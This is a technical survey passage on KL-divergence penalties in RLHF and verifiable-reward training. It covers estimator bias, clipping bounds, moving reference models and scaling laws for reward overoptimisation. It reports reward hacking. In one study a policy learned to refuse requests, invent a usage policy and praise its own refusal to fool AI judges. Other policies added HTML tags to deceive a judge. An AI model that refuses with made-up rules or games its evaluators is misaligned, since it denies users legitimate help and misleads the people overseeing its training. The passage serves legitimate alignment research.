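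With k3 in the loss, the derivative is (1 − w) times the derivative of log π, where w = π_ref/π. The factor 1 − w is 0.9 for a token that has become ten times more probable and almost 1 for one that has become a million times more probable, while the log-ratio rises from 2.3 to 13.8. Averaging over the policy's tokens removes the 1 and leaves the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the usual KL(π‖π_ref). For a single token that training has raised from 10^−12 to 50%, the reverse divergence is only 0.69 nats, while the usual one is 13.1. The common loss-side penalty is therefore much weaker against new behaviour than a penalty on the usual divergence would be.

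Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, identify another omission. A token affects which text comes next, and so affects the divergence at later tokens. For the usual KL divergence, the correct training weight for token i is

A_i − β · Σ_{j ≥ i} log( π(y_j)/π_ref(y_j) ),

where A_i measures how much better the response's reward was than expected, and each probability is conditional on the preceding text. The loss-side penalty differentiates only the cost at the current token and leaves out the later ones. Suppose an opening word has the same probability under both models but leads to text on which they differ by 10 nats. The correct weight includes a charge of 10β for choosing that word, whereas the loss-side penalty charges nothing. Using fresh samples doesn't solve this problem.

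Putting the KL penalty in the reward can restore the later log-ratios, but it conflicts with GRPO's scaling. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. If all the responses are correct, their penalized rewards differ only by β times the difference in log-ratio. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed with this version on all three models they tested. They instead compute the group score from the original reward, then subtract the later log-ratios.

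### Clipping the log-ratio

Rare responses with enormous log-ratios make training unstable, so developers sometimes clip each log-ratio to lie between −τ and τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. They assume that both the true reward and the learned reward lie between 0 and 1. The developer measures the learned reward minus the clipped penalty on n prompts, with K responses to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, this measurement differs from the true reward minus the exact penalty by at most the sum of

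- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) · ( √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)) )
- reward shift: √(1 + χ²) · ε
- clipping error: β · E_π[ |ℓ − ℓ_τ| ].

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution its training data came from, and χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from that distribution. ℓ is the exact log-ratio and ℓ_τ is the clipped one. The reward-shift term comes from the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as the earlier bounds on misspecified rewards.

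With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling error is 0.21, a fifth of the reward's range. More data would reduce this error but not the clipping error, because clipping changes what the developer measures.

The harmful response whose probability rose from 10^−12 to 10^−3 has a log-ratio of 20.7. Clipping the log-ratio at 10 removes about half of the response's contribution to the divergence, yet the clipping error is only 0.001. The reward-shift term is far larger, because this one response makes √(1 + χ²) equal to 1,000. A reward model with ε = 0.001 then has an error bound of 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The developer would also have trouble discovering this, because a sample of 500 responses used to estimate χ² has a 61% chance of not containing the harmful response.

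New prompts also increase the reward shift. If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the labelled data but half of what users send, that difference multiplies ε by about 5, even if the policy never changes.

Tang and colleagues derive the threshold τ that minimizes their bound. In this example, it clips the largest 14% of log-ratios by absolute value. This is a sensible compromise for estimating an average, but the responses with clipped log-ratios are the ones a safety reviewer would most want to examine. The bound also accounts for using the same evaluation data to choose a checkpoint, which increases the sampling error by about 36% for 20 checkpoints.

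### Moving the reference model

Everything so far assumes a fixed reference model. A developer may instead train in rounds, copying the current policy at the end of each round and using the copy as the next reference. The measured divergence then returns to zero, although the model hasn't changed. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting human labels in batches, each using fresh samples from the latest policy. Developers can update the reward model this way while keeping the original reference, so they have to specify separately whether the reference also changes.

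KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the sum of the rounds' budgets doesn't bound the total divergence from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response one time in a million, and each round has a budget of 1 nat, measured from the model at the start of that round. The table shows the highest probability the response can reach and the resulting divergence from the original model.

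| Rounds completed | Highest probability | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 68% | 8.7 |
| 3 | 100% | 13.8 |

A single 2-nat budget measured from the original model would have kept the probability below 18%. Ratio caps multiply across rounds, so three rounds with a log-ratio cap of 1 could raise a one-in-a-million probability by a factor of at most e³, to about 20 in a million.

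The reference can also move continuously. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025) allows either a fixed reference or an exponential moving average of earlier policies. A moving average follows the policy with a delay, so the penalty discourages rapid change but doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total over a long run.

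A developer who offers a KL figure as safety evidence has to name the reference model and say whether it was ever updated, because a low average KL from the latest reference during training doesn't limit how far the model is from the original reference. The developer also has to report the direction of the KL divergence, the prompts, the sample size and the settings used to generate text.

### Training without a KL term

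Many recent methods for mathematics and programming have no KL penalty. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It drops the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point, so the restriction "is not necessary". It scores answers with a rule instead of a reward model because reward models are prone to reward hacking.

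DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 50%, compared with 30% for a basic GRPO run. The published breakdown of this gain covers changes to clipping, sampling, averaging over tokens and the treatment of overlong answers, but not the removal of the KL term, so the gain isn't evidence that the removal helped.

The recipe keeps PPO's limit on how much a token's probability can change per batch, but raises the upper limit from a factor of 1.2 to 1.28 so that rare but useful tokens can become common faster. Even if the limit held exactly, a token's probability could go from one in a million to 50% in 54 batches. Setting β = 0 also removes the cap on KL that a penalty implies when the reward is bounded.

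Other papers have also dropped the KL term. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in doing so for training on very long outputs, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO in all its reinforcement-learning stages. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues set β to zero "for simplicity in optimization", although part of their reward comes from a learned model that scores conciseness. They count that score only when the answer is correct, which limits what the policy can gain by exploiting it. In an earlier run with a length-based reward, the reward rose while the responses became much shorter, and the model fell back on memorised answers. They call this reward hacking. They didn't repeat the run with a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether one would have prevented this.

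Some papers still keep a divergence term. Wang, Gao and Ke include a KL penalty in their stated objective for verifiable rewards, to limit drift and stabilise training when data are scarce. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) applies a divergence term to part of the training data to preserve variety in the model's answers. Both aims concern training quality, and neither requires a small total divergence.

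Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of a KL term depends on the model. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts solved an AIME 2024 problem.

| Model | No KL term | KL in the loss | Later log-ratios included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 25.8% | 27.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.4% | 46.5% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 53.1% | 51.3% | 63.9% |

The usual loss-side penalty helped the 4-billion-parameter model considerably and made little difference to the other two. These scores measure mathematical ability, so they don't show whether the penalty also limited harmful changes.

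A program that checks answers removes much of the error in judging correctness, but it doesn't check everything the designers care about. A model can reach the right number through invalid reasoning, or pass the tests with code that does damage elsewhere. Developers who train with β = 0 can still measure the final model's divergence from the original, but nothing in the training objective keeps that divergence small.

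## What happens to true reward as divergence grows

Developers can't tell from the proxy reward and the measured divergence when further training has started to make a model worse. To find that point, researchers need a second measure of quality that training doesn't optimise, and they have to apply it repeatedly as the divergence grows. Human judgements are expensive to collect on that scale, so most of these experiments use a stronger model as the judge.

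### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score stands in for the true utility V. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. The gold score has mean 0 and variance 1 under the initial policy, which serves as the reference model.

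As the divergence grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score rose much further. With d = √KL, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The paper uses α and β for a and b, but β is the KL penalty here. A large a means gold reward rises quickly at first, and a large b means the gains soon wear off. The square root matches Mroueh's bound, in which the largest possible gain in a light-tailed reward grows with √KL.

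Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They trust the reinforcement-learning formula less near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite. It is therefore of little use for budgets far below 1 nat, where the guarantee for bounded utilities is most useful.

Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the divergence at which gold reward peaks:

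- best-of-n: KL = (a/2b)²
- reinforcement learning: KL = e^(2a/b − 2)

With best-of-n, gold reward returns to its starting value at four times the divergence at which it peaks. With reinforcement learning, it does so at about 7.4 times. Past that point, the formulas predict a policy worse than the reference model.

If gold scores are normally distributed under the reference model, a divergence of 2 nats could lower their average by as much as two standard deviations. The initial rise shows that optimizing an ordinary learned proxy is far from this worst case, at least at the start, which is encouraging for KL budgets.

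Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so gold reward peaked at a larger divergence and reached a higher value. Training proxies on more labeled comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues explain that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare how much different algorithms optimise. A limit of 6 nats that works for best-of-n therefore can't be used to set the limit for PPO.

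### A penalty as early stopping

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. In separate runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that gold reward depended only on the policy's divergence. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower divergence, but gold reward was no higher than in an unpenalised run at the same divergence. They compare the penalty's effect to early stopping and warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

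The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence. This is expected because the exact optimum of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward U of any policy with the same divergence. That optimum need not have the highest true reward V, and in these runs the extra proxy reward only widened the gap between U and V.

If a penalty works like early stopping, it protects the model only when the policy settles before the peak in gold reward. A weaker penalty slows the policy but still lets it pass the peak. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy moves without correcting the proxy.

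### What a gold model can stand for

A gold model can measure how much quality is lost because the proxy reproduces the labels imperfectly, but not how much is lost because the labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their setup. For instance, a gold model trained on Ziegler and colleagues' summary labels would have rewarded copying. The proxy and the gold model may also share mistakes, which would make the proxy look more accurate than it is.

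One of the paper's examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model mistakenly scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. The scores jump up and down because this is a single prompt, while the smooth curves describe averages over many.

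Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more serious failure with much newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used those judges to train three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the judges gave a score directly, proxy reward rose and gold reward fell, which is the familiar pattern. But when the judges reasoned before scoring, gold reward became very high.

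The Llama policy got its high scores by learning to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare its own refusal appropriate. This trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini-2.0-flash. The training run would have looked successful on a plot of gold reward alone. Liu, Yu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because they hadn't seen it improve performance, so their main runs don't show whether a tight KL budget would have prevented the trick.

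### More data and other training methods

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods such as direct preference optimisation, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula's fitting error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length changed the relationship between KL and win rate, but overoptimisation remained and may have worsened.

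For methods that do use a reward model, more labels should let the policy move further before gold reward peaks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much further. In their theoretical model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and the training data contain M comparisons. A policy within K nats of the reference model can then gain at most

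σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The second limit applies because the labels carry information only about responses that appear in a comparison. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), additional divergence can't produce much additional gain. Ten times as many labels therefore extend the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

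Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. Returns to data clearly diminish, but these results hardly distinguish the two logarithmic curves. The evidence for √(log M) was stronger with the larger proxies. The pattern also held after random noise changed about a third of the labels.

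The useful budget in this theory isn't a safety limit. In the proof, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the labels, so exceeding the budget wastes divergence without lowering expected gold reward, but real proxies have errors that optimisation can exploit. The experiments covered only best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled responses, so the 2.3-nat rule remains untested for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

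### Avoiding sharp peaks in the proxy

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate instead of keeping it near the reference model. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy, where a slight change to a response changes its score a lot. If the true reward varies smoothly, such a peak must be an error. Their method, gradient regularisation, therefore maximises

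E_π[U] − γ·‖∇E_π[U]‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and γ sets the strength. The second term favours flat regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the average proxy reward. The objective contains no reference model and puts no limit on divergence. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, neither of which describes text, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

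The researchers first tested reference resets, a KL penalty whose reference model is periodically replaced by the current policy. On Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as judge, resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate against the dataset's summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's win rate barely changed, going from 82.5% to 82.0%.

If each stage of training reached its optimum, i stages with resets would give the same policy as one stage with the penalty β/i. But for Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the gold reward that resets achieved. This suggests that gold reward can depend on how a policy is trained as well as on its divergence. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to training long enough between resets for the gradient to shrink, and the proxy's measured error shrank along with it.

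They then compared four methods on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the results. The table gives win rates against reference responses for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
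| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty clearly beat no penalty at every size. All the runs used early stopping, so an earlier stop alone doesn't explain the advantage. This differs from Gao and colleagues' result, but they compared policies at equal divergence, and the policies in this table weren't matched that way. The researchers also tuned the strength of each method, so a developer who had to fix β in advance might get less from the KL penalty than these figures suggest.

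The quality of the reward model affected the ranking. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline for a total of three starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularisation did much better than the two KL methods when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, reference resets did slightly better.

#### Judges and answer checkers

How much a KL penalty helped also depended on the source of the reward. An experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared rewards from a rule that checked the answer and its format with rewards from a Qwen2.5-1.5B judge that had access to the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

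| Reward | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The 1.5B policy trained on the judge's scores gives the clearest evidence for KL as a safeguard. Without a KL penalty, its accuracy fell almost to zero, and with one it rose by 18 percentage points. The researchers saw unpenalised policies add brackets and HTML tags that fooled the judge. With the more reliable rule-based reward, there was no such collapse to prevent, and the penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy by about eight points.

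*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar drawback in a study of reward hacking with automatically checked answers. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced reward hacking. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's mixture of honest solutions and hacks, which helps only if training would otherwise produce a worse mixture.

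Gradient regularisation could also fail if a proxy had a broad, flat region of wrong answers, because the method would favour that region. Ackermann and colleagues didn't observe this, but they warn that the size of the gradient would then be a misleading warning sign.

### Penalising only suspicious samples

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose proxy reward looks least trustworthy. These images rank much higher in their batch under the proxy than under two other reward models. The images come from diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each step is a random choice with a known probability, so the same penalty applies as for text. The method also resets the reference model from time to time and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

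The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxies: how accurately an image renders requested text, and how well it follows instructions about objects and their arrangement. One independent check was HPSv3, a model of human preferences between images. Each pair of columns in the table comes from a separate training run, with the same number of steps for every method.

| Method | Text proxy | HPSv3 after text training | Object proxy | HPSv3 after object training |
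|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on all samples | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty with resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

A uniform KL penalty protected image quality better than GARDO on this measure, but the proxy reward rose more slowly. GARDO matched the proxy reward of training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, but after object training its HPSv3 score was still below the original model's. He et al. present GARDO as providing both fast learning and protection, but the table supports the claim about fast learning more strongly.

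The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting samples, because the selective version also used a coefficient four times as large and reset its reference. HPSv3 is a cleaner test than Aesthetic and ImageReward, two of the paper's other "unseen" measures, because the method uses those two reward models to choose which images to penalise.

A uniform penalty can also hold back useful new abilities. The researchers trained the model to draw one to nine objects, then asked it to draw ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% after training with a strong uniform penalty, 28% after training without a penalty, and 38% after training with GARDO.

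### Average reward and rare harm

All of these experiments measure average quality. A policy can improve on average while a rare harmful response becomes far more common. Suppose training raises the probability of such a response from one in a million to one in a thousand, and its gold score is 10 standard deviations below average. This lowers the average gold score by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small to see on a plot where scores change by whole standard deviations.

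*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely average reward and rare failures can differ. The researchers trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, to complete the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact total probability of completions containing words from a list of mostly swear words.

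Standard reinforcement learning reduced the probability of bad completions quickly at first, but then made little further progress. It directly lowers the probability of a bad completion only when it samples one, which happens less often as the model improves. Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-scoring completions that the policy might still produce, and then makes them less likely. RePULSe reached a much lower probability of bad completions with almost the same average reward. It also achieved a better balance between average reward and bad completions than standard training when the researchers added a KL penalty to the reward.

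In this test the classifier could recognise bad outputs, so the remaining problem was finding them. A misspecified reward is worse because it may give a harmful response a high score, in which case searching for low scores would miss it. To support a claim about rare harm, developers need a direct estimate of its probability or a cap on the likelihood ratio, even if they know exactly where average gold reward peaks.

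### Why a budget may not transfer

A developer might fit Gao and colleagues' formula to one training run and use the KL divergence at its peak as the budget for the next. Small changes in the fit can make that budget badly wrong. Suppose two reward models both have a = 1, but b is 1/3 for the first and 1/2 for the second. Under reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at about 55 nats with the first and at 7.4 nats with the second. At 55 nats, the second policy's gold reward has fallen back to the reference model's. The difference is hard to detect early in training, because the formula predicts the same gold reward for both at 1 nat.

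The reward model's size and training data both affect b, and a new task can change which of the model's mistakes the policy can exploit. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of ten nats when training for positive sentiment, but that much divergence already made Cohen and colleagues' simulated teacher worse. Even with the same reward model, a budget chosen for best-of-n doesn't suit PPO, and the resets in Ackermann and colleagues' runs changed how much gold reward a policy could reach.

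Collecting new labels during training also moves the peak in gold reward. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh data, by assuming that a and b stay constant and that √KL adds up over rounds. Gold reward would then peak at k² times the original divergence, or 16 times as many nats for four rounds. They expect this to fail for large k, and they had not tested the assumptions.

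The similar peaks for two policy sizes are the best evidence that a KL budget can carry over from one policy to another, at least when both are trained against the same reward model. But both policies were GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can. The Llama model that invented usage policies was small by 2026 standards, yet it found a strategy that deceived much stronger judges.
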